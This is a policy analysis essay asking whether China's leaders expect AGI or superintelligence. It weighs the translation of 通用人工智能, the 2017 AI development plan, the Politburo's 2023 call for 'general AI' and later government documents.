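# Does China's top leadership expect AGI or superintelligence? The evidence

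## What the question asks, and whose beliefs are at issue

China's leaders have treated artificial intelligence as a national priority since at least 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. It is less clear what kind of technology they think AI is. They may expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at essentially all mental tasks, or even superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at those tasks. Or they may see AI as a powerful general-purpose tool, closer to electricity or the computer, whose value comes from its use in factories, hospitals and government offices. Specialists on China disagree about this, partly because they use the same words for different beliefs and partly because translators render one Chinese term in more than one way.

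China's top leadership is a small group. Xi Jinping is state president and general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, the most powerful post in the country. The Politburo, which ranks below him, had 24 members in 2023. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that they include officials from the Party, the state and the army. The Politburo's inner core is the Standing Committee. The premier, Li Qiang, runs the State Council with several vice premiers. One of them, Ding Xuexiang, also leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body in charge of science policy.

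Many other people in China talk about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has called it his firm's goal, and several city and provincial governments have programmes with the term in their titles. These statements and programmes are not direct evidence of what Xi or the Politburo believes. A contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, described the country's AI world in early 2025 as a patchwork in which some founders dream of AGI while policymakers put practical gains first.

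### Why the answer matters

Much of the American debate on AI policy rests on an assumption about what Beijing believes. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes and then questions the argument that the United States and China are in a decisive race to AGI, that whoever gets there first gains a permanent advantage, and that Washington's only rational course is therefore to build as fast as possible while denying Beijing chips. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, sums up American thinking as "The nation first to true super-intelligence wins everything." OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, has warned of an "AI arms race".

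The usual reply is that China is competing for something other than AGI, or is not racing at all. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race story "powerful, yet misleading", and notes that American commissions and think tanks have used it to call for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, makes a similar case about companies: American firms focus on AGI, while most Chinese developers compete on other things and discuss AGI less, though Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, are exceptions. A writer in American Affairs grants that Beijing wants international leadership in AI but thinks it measures success differently from Washington.

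Chinese state media have taken up the reply too. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the English-language state magazine *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) asks whether China and the United States can compete without falling into permanent confrontation. An article like that is weak evidence of what China's leaders privately believe, because Beijing would have reason to calm American readers whether or not its leaders were racing.

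Johnson (2025) disagrees in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He argues that the Party pursues both AGI and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one strategy, and that the talk of applications doesn't mean the Party is indifferent to AGI.

The answer matters for American policy. If Xi expects AGI soon and expects it to settle the rivalry with the United States, an American slowdown without a matching Chinese one could give him the chance he is waiting for to pull ahead. If he doesn't, Washington and Beijing are competing for different things, and an American crash programme might persuade Beijing to start its own.

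### Four different claims

"China takes AGI seriously" can mean any of the following:

1. AI is vital to the country's economy and security.
2. General AI is a goal that researchers should pursue and the state should support.
3. AGI will arrive at some point.
4. AGI will arrive within years, and its arrival will decide the contest between the great powers.

Someone who holds the last of these beliefs will normally hold the others too, but the reverse does not follow. Much writing on the subject nonetheless treats evidence for an earlier belief as evidence for a later one, without saying so. In October 2018 Xi called AI a key "strategic lever" in global technological competition. Johnson reads the speech as a blueprint that presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi did not use the term. But Chinese leaders say similar things about semiconductors and batteries. The remark is good evidence that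 Xi thinks AI is vital, but neither it nor any number of similar remarks is evidence that he expects human-level machines within years.

Evidence of research is stronger, but it also doesn't establish what top leaders expect. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most dealt with routine applications, but CSET found enough work on forerunners of AGI to judge that Chinese claims to be pursuing it are genuine. In 2020 scientists set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with the backing of the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. So parts of the Chinese state think general AI is worth funding, but that doesn't mean leaders expect it to be decisive soon. Governments also fund research on nuclear fusion, and few ministers expect fusion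 to settle a great-power rivalry by 2030.

The last claim combines a belief about timing with a belief about consequences. ChinaTalk's contributor defines an "AGI-pilled" person as somebody who thinks AI that surpasses people in essentially every kind of thinking is likely within years rather than decades, and that this justifies huge investment. The usual reason for thinking AGI decisive is that AI might build better versions of itself, so the leader's advantage would keep growing. But a person could accept the short timetable and doubt that the advantage would keep growing. They might expect rivals to copy each breakthrough within months, and the country that puts the technology into the most factories and offices to win. A government led by people who thought this way would push applications very hard. An emphasis on applications is therefore compatible with a belief in AGI, though it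 is evidence against a belief that whoever builds it first wins outright.

ChinaTalk's contributor sensibly suggests that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, would show that the leadership holds the fourth claim.

### A phrase with two translations

The Chinese phrase at the centre of the dispute is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "for general use". Heide lists three English versions, which translators choose between by context: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

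The choice of translation can change the meaning of a sentence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030, contains the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which can be correctly translated as either "explore paths to the development of artificial general intelligence" or "explore ways of developing general-purpose AI". To an English reader, the first suggests that the state is setting out to build a machine that can match people at everything, while the second suggests that it wants more versatile AI systems. When a post on the forum LessWrong reported the clause under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, some readers objected that "general-purpose" was the better translation, and one of them concluded that the phrase was "genuinely ambiguous". Even in the stronger translation, the clause only sets a goal of exploratory research. The planners give no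 date and do not mention how success would affect the balance of power.

Even scholars who have read far more Chinese material than most disagree about whether the Chinese phrase often translated as "AGI" means AGI, and Hannas and Chang have taken both positions. For *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), a CSET study, Hannas, Chang and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the phrase refers to more broadly capable AI, which might match human intelligence, fall short of it or exceed it. They avoided "AGI" where they could because they thought it tied the idea too closely to the human mind. In a later interview, published in Kuo's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, Hannas and Chang said they had studied thousands of documents and found that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI"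 in brackets after the Chinese. They also said that China and the United States have the same end goal. By their account, Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposed the Chinese phrase for the concept that Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but kept his own because he feared that people would misread the initials "GAI". The University of Hong Kong's glossary entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI)* also gives a variant of the phrase as the standard Chinese for AGI.

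Chinese writers' use of "general AI" is hard to reduce to a rule. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, an article translated by CSET, reports an interview with Zhu, the founding director of the Beijing institute. The translator chose "general purpose AI" and explained in a note that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. That may be true of most writers, but Zhu plainly means something more. His general AI must complete an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from its own values, and he wants it to share humans' expressive capacities.

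Hannas and Chang's account of this interchangeability is persuasive for scientists, some of whom took the idea directly from the AGI research community. It is less persuasive for the officials who draft Party documents, so the neutral translation "general AI" is safer in those documents unless the context makes the meaning clear.

通用大模型 means "general-purpose large model", a model like those behind ChatGPT that can handle many sorts of request. At a meeting in June 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its units to plan for these alongside "industry-specific large models". "General-purpose" here therefore means versatile, as opposed to built for one industry such as steelmaking. Models of both kinds already exist. Johnson counts the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but the phrase doesn't support that conclusion.

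"Strong AI" (强人工智能) is an older term, close to AGI in Chinese usage and contrasted with "weak" AI built for one task, so it leaves less room for a modest reading. "Superintelligence" (超级智能) leaves almost none. In English, though, "superintelligence" has become the vaguer term. By late 2026 officials in Washington had begun to use it, and its initials "SI", to mean AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains that SI is what people commonly call AI. When an American official reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence, the word alone no longer shows that anyone in the room meant a machine smarter than humanity.

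### How the leadership's views reach the public

Chinese leaders rarely give interviews, and the Party does not publish minutes of their meetings, so outsiders rely on a few kinds of official text. These differ in how firmly they bind officials and in how closely they match what a leader actually said. The table lists them roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Authority | Closeness to a leader's words |
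|---|---|---|
| Report to the Party congress | Highest: later plans and policies must rest on it | Second: the general secretary delivers it, but it is a collective text |
| Five-Year Plan | Very high: sets goals for the whole government | Fifth: the work of planners |
| Readout of a Politburo meeting | High: gives the agreed line | Third: short, with no individual speaker |
| Readout of a study session | High: shows how officials should understand policy | First: summarises Xi's own remarks |
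| State Council opinion | Solid: instructs ministries and provinces | Fourth: issued by the premier's cabinet |
| Signed article in Party media | Varies with the author and the outlet | Last, unless a leader is the author |

The Party congress meets once every five years. Its report is "the most authoritative public recitation of Party policy on all major matters", according to Alice Miller, a historian of Chinese politics quoted in ChinaTalk's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*. The last congress met in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next is due in 2027. The latest report therefore predates the technology that made AGI a subject of everyday conversation.

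Five-Year Plans come next, and one commenter on the LessWrong post argued that such a plan counts for more than the 2017 AI plan because its goals usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial chiefs. A State Council "opinion" (意见), despite the name, is an instruction. The State Council (2025) addressed its opinions on the AI+ initiative, a programme to use AI in every sector, to all provincial governments and ministries.

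A readout is the official summary of a closed meeting, which state media publish in place of a transcript. Readouts can be very thin. The one for the June 2025 Politburo meeting disclosed a single agenda item, a set of regulations on Party decision-making bodies (Bishop 2025, *June Politburo meeting and study session*). Bishop expected some analysts to take the regulations as a sign of a check on Xi's power, but he leaned towards nearly the opposite reading. The Politburo's April 2023 call for the development of general AI also comes from a readout.

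At study sessions, the Politburo hears a lecture, usually from an academic, and then Xi speaks. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, established the sessions in 2002, and the Politburo had held 144 by October 2020, according to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021). Leaders don't use them to make up their minds, and the lectures are prepared well in advance. ChinaTalk's account of the April 2025 session on AI describes Party staff choosing an expert and working on the lecture with him, with up to three dress rehearsals. One lecturer in 2013 said that the preparation took over three months. The lecture usually stays unpublished, and the public gets a summary of Xi's closing remarks. Ministries do pick up these remarks. In 2021, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 study session in its guidance on blockchain. The sessions are also public messaging. When they were still new, the Jamestown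 Foundation's *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books* cautioned that they reveal the leaders' priorities, or at least what the leaders want the public to think their priorities are.

Foreign governments occasionally add to the public record. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, so the only source is the American side.

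Articles in Party media are the most plentiful source and the hardest to weigh. Analysts look for set phrases (提法, *tífǎ*), which the Party repeats and changes deliberately. The China Media Project, a research group, treats a new or missing phrase in *People's Daily* as a clue to what the leaders want. The outlet matters as much as the wording. *People's Daily*, the Party's own newspaper, ranks at the top, while *Global Times*, a tabloid that foreign reporters often quote, ranks near the bottom. *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, prints edited texts of Xi's speeches, which are as close to his own words as published sources get. Its other articles carry less authority. When one of them warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, jacquesthibs (2026) noted in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers might take it for the journal's own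 view and not a shift in policy.

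## General and strong AI in the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

China's government had an AI plan before 2017. The *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, covers uses such as smart homes, self-driving cars, wearable devices and robots. The New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council published on 20 July 2017, was far more ambitious. It runs to 2030 and puts basic research first among its tasks. It also contains the Chinese phrase for general AI, and Johnson begins his account of Beijing's pursuit of AGI with this plan.

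The plan grew out of a proposal by scientists, according to Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, who described its origins at a briefing the day after publication (State Council Information Office, 2017). In July 2016, Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major state AI programme. The central leadership quickly agreed and also ordered a plan. Under Vice Premier Liu Yandong, the Ministry of Science and Technology drafted the text with the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency. Several hundred experts, some from companies, took part. The Politburo Standing Committee and the State Council's executive meeting then approved the plan.

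That approval makes the plan a better guide to the leadership's views than a ministry's own document would be, but the members of the Standing Committee didn't necessarily have a view on every research topic in such a long, technical text. The plan's opening claim probably does come from the top. Li told reporters that Xi had issued several written instructions on AI, in which he said the technology would profoundly change human social life and change the world, and the plan uses almost the same words. People have made the same sweeping claim about the internet.

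### Three stages to 2030

The Chinese text of the plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), sets out the goals of China's State Council for 2020, 2025 and 2030. All amounts are minimums, in yuan.

| By | Standing in the world | Research | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries overall | Important progress in theory and core technology | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
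| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and in AI that can learn autonomously | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall in theory, technology and applications | Major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

Each stage also has goals for regulation. By 2025, for instance, China was to have a first set of AI laws and the ability to assess the safety of AI systems.

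The plan's best-known goal is for China to become a leading centre of AI innovation (世界主要人工智能创新中心) by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the phrase as "the world's primary AI innovation center", but it could also mean "a major world centre of AI innovation", because Chinese has no articles and 主要 can mean "main" or "major". Under either translation, the goal concerns China's standing relative to other countries.

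The New Generation AI Development Plan measures success by China's rank in AI, the size of the industry and how widely people use AI. Apart from a breakthrough in autonomous learning, it sets no threshold for what machines should be able to do. If the plan anticipated AGI before 2030, its timetable omitted the most important event of the period. Caution might explain the omission, but the plan is not cautious elsewhere, forecasting that AI would give China a new cycle of growth lasting a decade or even several decades.

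### Where the terms occur

The phrase 通用人工智能, "general AI", occurs once in the plan, in a box headed "Basic theories" that lists eight branches of theory for researchers to work on. The first branch, "big data intelligence", lists five topics, followed by "etc." The fifth is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theory". The other four are new methods that combine data with human knowledge, computing models for language and images, deep reasoning and creative AI, and decision-making with incomplete information. General AI does not come up in the main text's paragraph on big data intelligence or in the goals for any of the three stages.

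DigiChina's translators rendered the fifth topic as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". "Data models" should be "mathematical models" (数学模型). "Common" is a fair translation of 通用 in other contexts, and elsewhere in the plan the word describes chips, software and technical standards. Readers of this translation would have no reason to suspect that the Chinese might refer to AGI. But the experts who contributed to this list belonged to a community that, by Hannas and Chang's account, used "AGI" and the Chinese phrase translated here as "common AI" interchangeably. Whoever proposed the topic may have meant AGI, even if the officials who kept it in the draft understood it more loosely.

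The plan does not use the term "strong AI". A search for 强人工智能 returns false matches because Chinese is written without spaces between words. The character 强 is also the second half of the verbs 加强 ("strengthen") and 增强 ("enhance"), so the Chinese for a phrase like "strengthen AI standards research" contains the string.

The plan also doesn't mention superintelligence. The characters 超级智能 appear once, in a box on supporting platforms, but as part of a longer phrase about a large-scale environment for "super intelligent computing". That environment and the item next to it, a supercomputing centre for AI, are both facilities for running AI programs.

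Four other passages come closer to AGI in substance:

- The section on advanced machine learning asks for AI that is easy to explain and has "strong generalisation" (强泛化能力). In machine learning, generalisation is a model's ability to perform well on cases that it did not meet in training.
- A passage on perception asks for "superhuman" sensing, and the matching item in the box mentions sensing beyond the abilities of human vision.
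- In the passage on chips, the drafters call for brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning and of growth in their intelligence.
- The passage on "hybrid-augmented intelligence" sets the aim of systems that learn and think at a level near or above that of human beings.

The last of these is the boldest sentence in the plan, and Johnson doesn't use it. It calls for a hybrid system, which the drafters describe as AI with a "human in the loop". People and machines work on a problem together in such a system, as when a driver and a car share control. A person with a good machine should be able to outperform a person alone, so aiming for a hybrid system doesn't mean expecting human-level AI that could do without the person.

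### What the drafters meant by "AI 2.0"

Pan (2016), *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, set out the idea behind the "new generation" in the plan's title while the plan was being prepared. Pan Yunhe was a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which organised the early research for the plan. His paper reviews 60 years of AI and highlights three failures. They include Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which spent 850 million dollars over ten years without solving its main technical problems, and Cyc, an American attempt to enter all of human common sense into a computer by hand. Pan concluded that AI had failed when it was out of step with its "information environment", meaning the data, networks and social demands of its day. By 2016 the internet, sensors and big data had changed that environment, and he called the new stage AI 2.0.

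Pan also thought that the field's goals had changed. Researchers had once wanted a computer to simulate human intelligence, but he saw the field turning to systems that combine people and machines, to crowds working together over the internet, and to large systems such as a "smart city". He therefore proposed five directions for research: AI based on big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media intelligence (which draws on text, images and sound together), human-machine hybrids, and autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles. The State Council's plan lists all five as priorities. When a television reporter asked Li how the new generation of AI differed from the old, he described five shifts that match the ones in Pan's paper, in the same order. Pan's paper is therefore a good guide to what the drafters had in mind.

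Pan thought that AI might surpass human beings in specialised fields, but that for general intelligence this was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years". This was a considered opinion, as earlier in the paper he mentions the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the warnings of famous scientists that AI could end the human race.

Pan's paper also helps explain the phrase about strong generalisation, which Johnson quotes as evidence that the plan aimed at general intelligence. Pan complained that deep-learning models were hard to explain and generalised badly, and he wanted AI 2.0 to be "explainable and more general". The plan pairs the same two qualities, so the phrase is better understood as a reference to deep learning's defects in 2016 than as a description of AGI. Many engineers wanted to fix those defects to build more reliable products.

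Li went further than Pan at the briefing, saying that the new generation of AI had to be distinguished from what would come after it as well as from what came before. He said that people internationally divide the development of AI into weak, strong and "super" AI. Weak AI uses existing techniques to improve the economy and society. Strong AI comes very close to human intelligence and would need a breakthrough in brain science, which, he said, most people internationally did not expect until around 2050. Super AI would follow after still greater advances. The new generation, by contrast, was AI built on big data and ideas borrowed from the brain.

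So the official who presented the plan knew the idea of superintelligence, discussed it in public and placed it well outside the plan's horizon. Li's date and Pan's differ by about a quarter of a century, but even the earlier one, 2050, is 20 years after the plan ends. Li also presented 2050 as the ordinary view abroad, not as an unusually cautious or bold Chinese forecast. His remarks suggest that people near the drafting accepted the third of the four claims, that human-level AI would probably arrive at some point. They count against the fourth, that it would come within years and be decisive.

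Li was a vice minister, however, and there is no record of whether the Standing Committee heard the same explanation. Another vice minister, Wang Zhigang, also explained the title without mentioning human-level machines. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), he defines the new generation by features such as deep learning, the combination of several disciplines and human-machine collaboration.

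### How much weight one line can bear

Johnson draws a much stronger conclusion. He writes that the plan "defines" new-generation AI to include general AI, and that this definition and the phrase on generalisation together made general intelligence a "core research target and policy horizon". He also writes that Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo put the plan's AGI objectives into operation.

The plan's text doesn't support this. It comes closest to defining the new generation of AI in its opening section, which lists traits including deep learning and human-machine collaboration but not general AI. General AI is hard to call a core target when it is listed last of five topics under one of eight branches of theory. None of the staged goals involves it, so there were no AGI objectives for Xi to put into operation a year later. Johnson's article is also inconsistent. He quotes the phrase from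 the plan, then writes a page later that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using it by name. That is wrong about the text, though it is closer to the truth about the plan's priorities than his main argument is.

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate replies that Beijing's priorities at the time were face recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation, all of them narrow uses. Much of the plan fits that description, with passages on smart courts, driverless ships, intelligent farms and policing with biometric identification. The plan also describes AI's role in keeping society stable as "irreplaceable", because it could promptly detect changes in the mood of groups. But the sceptic leaves out the research half of the plan. The State Council wanted work on theories that might change the whole paradigm of AI, including brain-inspired and quantum computing,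 and support for exploratory research on which scientists had not reached a consensus. General AI fits comfortably among these long-range scientific ambitions.

The plan's passages on work are better evidence of what its drafters expected than the phrases either side cites. The plan predicts that AI will take over more and more simple, repetitive or dangerous tasks, giving people more scope for creativity, and that there will be more high-quality jobs. It calls for retraining workers who do simple, repetitive work and others who lose their jobs to AI. Under the plan, collaboration between people and machines would become the mainstream way of producing goods and services. At the briefing, Li compared AI's effect on employment to that of the first machines and the assembly line, which in his view had created far more jobs than they destroyed.

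Retraining workers for creative jobs makes no sense if AGI is coming within the life of the plan, because AGI would compete for those jobs too. The plan describes a general-purpose technology whose effects would be large but similar to those of earlier ones. It is a public document, and a government might well keep an alarming forecast about jobs to itself. But the government would then also have had to keep the forecast out of its industrial targets and research priorities, and there is no sign that it did so.

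The plan's list of dangers covers employment, law and ethics, privacy and the norms of international relations. It tells regulators to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The only hint of machines escaping human purposes is the term 机器人异化, "robot alienation", which appears among the problems for international cooperation. The word 异化 can suggest something that turns against its maker, but the plan doesn't explain it.

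The single mention shows that general AI was a minor topic in the research that the state was willing to support in 2017, which is a weak form of the second of the four claims. The scientists kept their influence after the plan was published. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* describes a 27-member committee, mostly academics, that the science ministry set up that November to advise the government on its AI plans. The research megaproject that followed also kept to Pan's scheme. The Ministry of Science and Technology's call for proposals for 2020, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, organised the work around his five directions, and general AI was not one of them.

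## The Politburo's 2023 call for "general AI" and its official explanation

The Politburo used the term "general AI" less than six years after it appeared in a list of research topics. On 28 April 2023 Xi chaired one of the Politburo's quarterly meetings on the economy, and the readout included an instruction to attach importance to the development of general AI, create an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). Both Heide and the South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* report that no Politburo readout had included the term before.

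The sentence comes from a passage on industrial policy. According to the state broadcaster CGTN's same-day English report, *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), the Politburo called for a modern industrial system, then for self-reliance in science and technology, and then for electric vehicles, charging points, energy storage and a better power grid. It turned next to general AI and then to weak demand. The leaders wanted charging points built faster but asked officials only to take general AI seriously. They set no target or date for it and did not link it to great-power rivalry.

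CGTN translated the phrase as "general artificial intelligence". The South China Morning Post used "AGI", which its reporter explained as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies". That is a much weaker idea than human-level AI, so even in reports that used "AGI", the term didn't necessarily mean AI at that level.

### Five months after ChatGPT

People in China could not officially use ChatGPT, but Baidu, Alibaba, NetEase and SenseTime had all launched rivals by the time the Politburo met. On 3 April the science ministry announced a new office for AI planning and the start of a major AI research project, according to a Chinese brokerage's note on the Politburo meeting. Later that month the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published draft rules that would require companies to submit generative AI products for a security assessment before public release.

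The Politburo's sentence closely fits these events. "Innovation" covers the companies' efforts to catch up, and "risks" covers the regulator's concerns. The readout doesn't identify the risks, but the draft rules dealt with content about overthrowing the state, violence and pornography. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reports that a month later Xi chaired a meeting that called for better security governance of internet data and AI and for protecting "political security". Nothing in the readout suggests that the leaders were thinking of machines escaping human control, though the text is too short to rule it out.

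At the annual session of China's legislature in March 2023, some delegates called for an AGI "moonshot", according to a ChinaTalk account quoted in *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025).

### The explanation in the Party press

When the Politburo issues a one-sentence instruction, official newspapers usually explain any new phrases, and ministries then turn them into projects. ChinaTalk's sceptic relies on this process to argue that the leaders meant something modest. The sceptic points out that a couple of months after the meeting, *People's Daily* ran an article that referred directly to the Politburo's words and distinguished "specialised" AI from "general-purpose" AI. The article described general-purpose AI as able to do many kinds of task and still in its "early stages".

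This may have been one of two commentaries on AI that the newspaper ran in June 2023. *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), a South China Morning Post report republished by The Star, describes the second. The commentator expected general AI to become an important force in a new technological revolution, with a major impact on production and daily life. The commentary gave office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting as examples, and listed as problems a lack of certain advanced chips, online fraud, and threats to privacy and intellectual property. Large language models and related models could plausibly do all the jobs it listed, and criminals could already use them for fraud.

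The *People's Daily* explanation is good evidence of what officials were supposed to understand, but weaker evidence of what the leaders expected. The phrase "early stages" also does less to rule out an expectation of AGI than the sceptic suggests. A technology in its early stages already exists, so the writer probably saw current models as a first version of general AI, which leaves room for later versions to be far more capable. Someone who expected AGI in 2040, or even 2030, could have written the same sentence.

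Another official newspaper, *Economic Daily*, defined the term differently. The paper, which explains the Party's economic policy to the public, quoted the Politburo's sentence and described general AI as a system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn, as Heide notes. Autonomy and creativity go beyond versatility, but the definition does not compare general AI with human beings, and a system could have all four qualities to some degree while being far less capable than a competent adult. The Party press therefore agreed that general AI was broader than the AI of the 2010s, but did not settle how capable a system had to be to qualify.

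### What the industry ministry asked for

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave a more concrete answer. In July 2023, its vice minister, Xu Xiaolan, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that China's recent achievements included "general-purpose large models". She said the ministry's main theme would be combining AI with the real economy, according to Wang (2023), in *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*. The following month, the ministry drew up a competition whose title list included general AI.

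In *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), a notice dated 28 August, the ministry invited companies and research institutes to solve problems in four "future industries": the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. The ministry would normally choose no more than five applicants for each direction, give them up to two years, and have outside experts test the results. It promised no money of its own in the notice, although ChinaTalk's sceptic calls this a funding round. It asked the provinces and state-owned groups that nominated applicants to provide more support.

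Humanoid robots had 19 tasks and general AI had 12, which the ministry's general AI list sets out in full:

| Group | Tasks | Examples of what the ministry wanted by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Chips, computing clusters, data sets, software for managing AI risks | A general text collection of 10 terabytes; at least ten ways to detect or defend against data-security risks |
| Products | Large models for language, speech, vision, and several media together | A language model at the world's advanced level in Chinese and English; a multimedia model with a trillion parameters |
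| Applications | Manufacturing, public services, science, information security | Use in at least ten manufacturing companies; AI that drafts government documents or helps with diagnosis |

None of the tasks involves matching human ability in every area. The language model was to do very well on more than 30 benchmarks when given few or no examples to learn from, and to be used in car dashboards, robots or voice assistants. The risk software was to deal with poisoned training data, weaknesses in models, bias and illegal content.

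The list's task on science shows how the ministry understood the term. Officials wrote that by 2025 general AI should be assisting with every stage of scientific research. They meant this as a modest two-year project for a company or institute. The winner would speed up discovery in a field such as medicine or meteorology and build a set of research tools that could call on at least five specialised programs. The ministry clearly meant large models, because if general AI meant human-level AI here, it would have been forecasting AGI by 2025 and requesting it as part of this project.

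ChinaTalk's sceptic puts more weight on another number, saying that the projects aimed for data centres with "just 1,024 GPUs", a rounding error next to American clusters. That figure was a minimum, as the ministry wanted clusters that could expand to at least 1,024 cards and deliver more than 500 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). It also wanted chip makers to produce a training chip capable of at least 500 teraflops, or half a petaflop. A cluster of 1,024 such chips would reach 512 petaflops, just over the cluster requirement. The ministry also asked that the clusters work with the main Chinese and foreign software and resume an interrupted training run within minutes. It seems to have wanted proof that a Chinese system could train large models reliably.

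The sceptic is still right about the scale, since a ministry that thought it was preparing for a sprint to AGI would probably have set a higher minimum. But the competition had no budget of its own, so its minimum is a poor guide to how much computing power the state wanted overall. It is better evidence of this ministry's idea of general AI than of the leaders' ambitions.

### What the Politburo could have meant

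ChinaTalk's believer argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, because almost everyone who talked about AI in the spring of 2023 was talking about AGI. The brokerage note supports this. Its analysts told investors on the day of the meeting that the phrase mainly referred to machines that think like people and, like people, can do many different things. If analysts at a securities firm knew this meaning, the staff who drafted the Politburo's text almost certainly did too.

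The drafters could also have used a narrower term. The internet regulator had used "generative AI" (生成式人工智能) in its draft rules that month, and "large model" (大模型) was in common use. The drafters instead chose a phrase that some Chinese scientists used for AGI, and Politburo readouts rarely contain careless wording. This is the best argument for the stronger reading, because it suggests that the leaders were interested in where the technology might go as well as in products like ChatGPT.

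Even so, the choice can be explained without AGI. The Politburo was making economic policy, and ChatGPT mattered for that purpose because one system could do many jobs. "General" expresses this better than "generative", which refers to producing text or images. A reader could easily combine the two ideas. The brokerage, for example, defined general AI as machines that think like people, then recommended seven markets, including smart cars, smart household appliances and smart care for the elderly.

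Other Chinese writers used the phrase just as loosely. An editor's introduction to Li, Li and Zhang's *财经三人谈：通用AI元年已过，落地应用如何破局？*, a set of short commentaries on the website Huanqiu, called 2023 "the first year of general AI" because large models had arrived. Some scientists were more careful. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told a conference in June 2023 that generative AI offered a path to AGI but was not yet fully AGI, according to the institute's *2023夏季达沃斯* (2023). In a 2024 survey article, Miao Qinghai and colleagues also distinguished generative AI from general AI, by which they meant AGI. The philosopher Liu Yongmou concluded that technical writers had no consistent definition or measure of general AI, and urged policymakers to examine the competing uses carefully.

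The Politburo most likely meant large models and whatever they might grow into, without deciding whether that would include human-level AI. If so, the readout is evidence for the second of the four claims, that general AI is a goal the state should support, and it is the first such evidence from the top leadership as a group. We can infer little from it about the third, that AGI will arrive at some point, and it doesn't support the fourth, that AGI will arrive soon and be decisive. The leaders may have believed the fourth claim and kept it out of a public text on the economy, but the instructions that reached lower officials don't reflect that belief.

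City governments read the phrase both ways at once. Within weeks of the meeting, Beijing's city government had plans for general AI that focused mainly on computing power and data for large models but also supported research into other routes to general AI.

### How the phrase faded

Johnson describes AGI moving steadily from an implicit objective to an explicit policy goal by 2025, but the wording in the texts closest to the top leadership became less explicit. He does not mention the April 2023 readout, the Politburo's clearest use of the phrase in the period he covers.

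In March 2024 the premier's annual government work report, which sets the government's priorities for the year, launched the AI+ initiative. According to ChinaTalk's account of that year's legislative session, which Rinehart quotes, most delegates regarded AGI as a distant goal detached from China's economic reality, a marked change from the moonshot talk of the previous spring. In July 2024 the Central Committee, the body of a few hundred senior officials that elects the Politburo, held its Third Plenum and adopted a decision on reform that refers to "generative AI". The 2025 work report continued the AI+ initiative and promoted the wide application of large models, along with AI phones and computers. The phrase "general AI" appears to be absent from both work reports and the decision.

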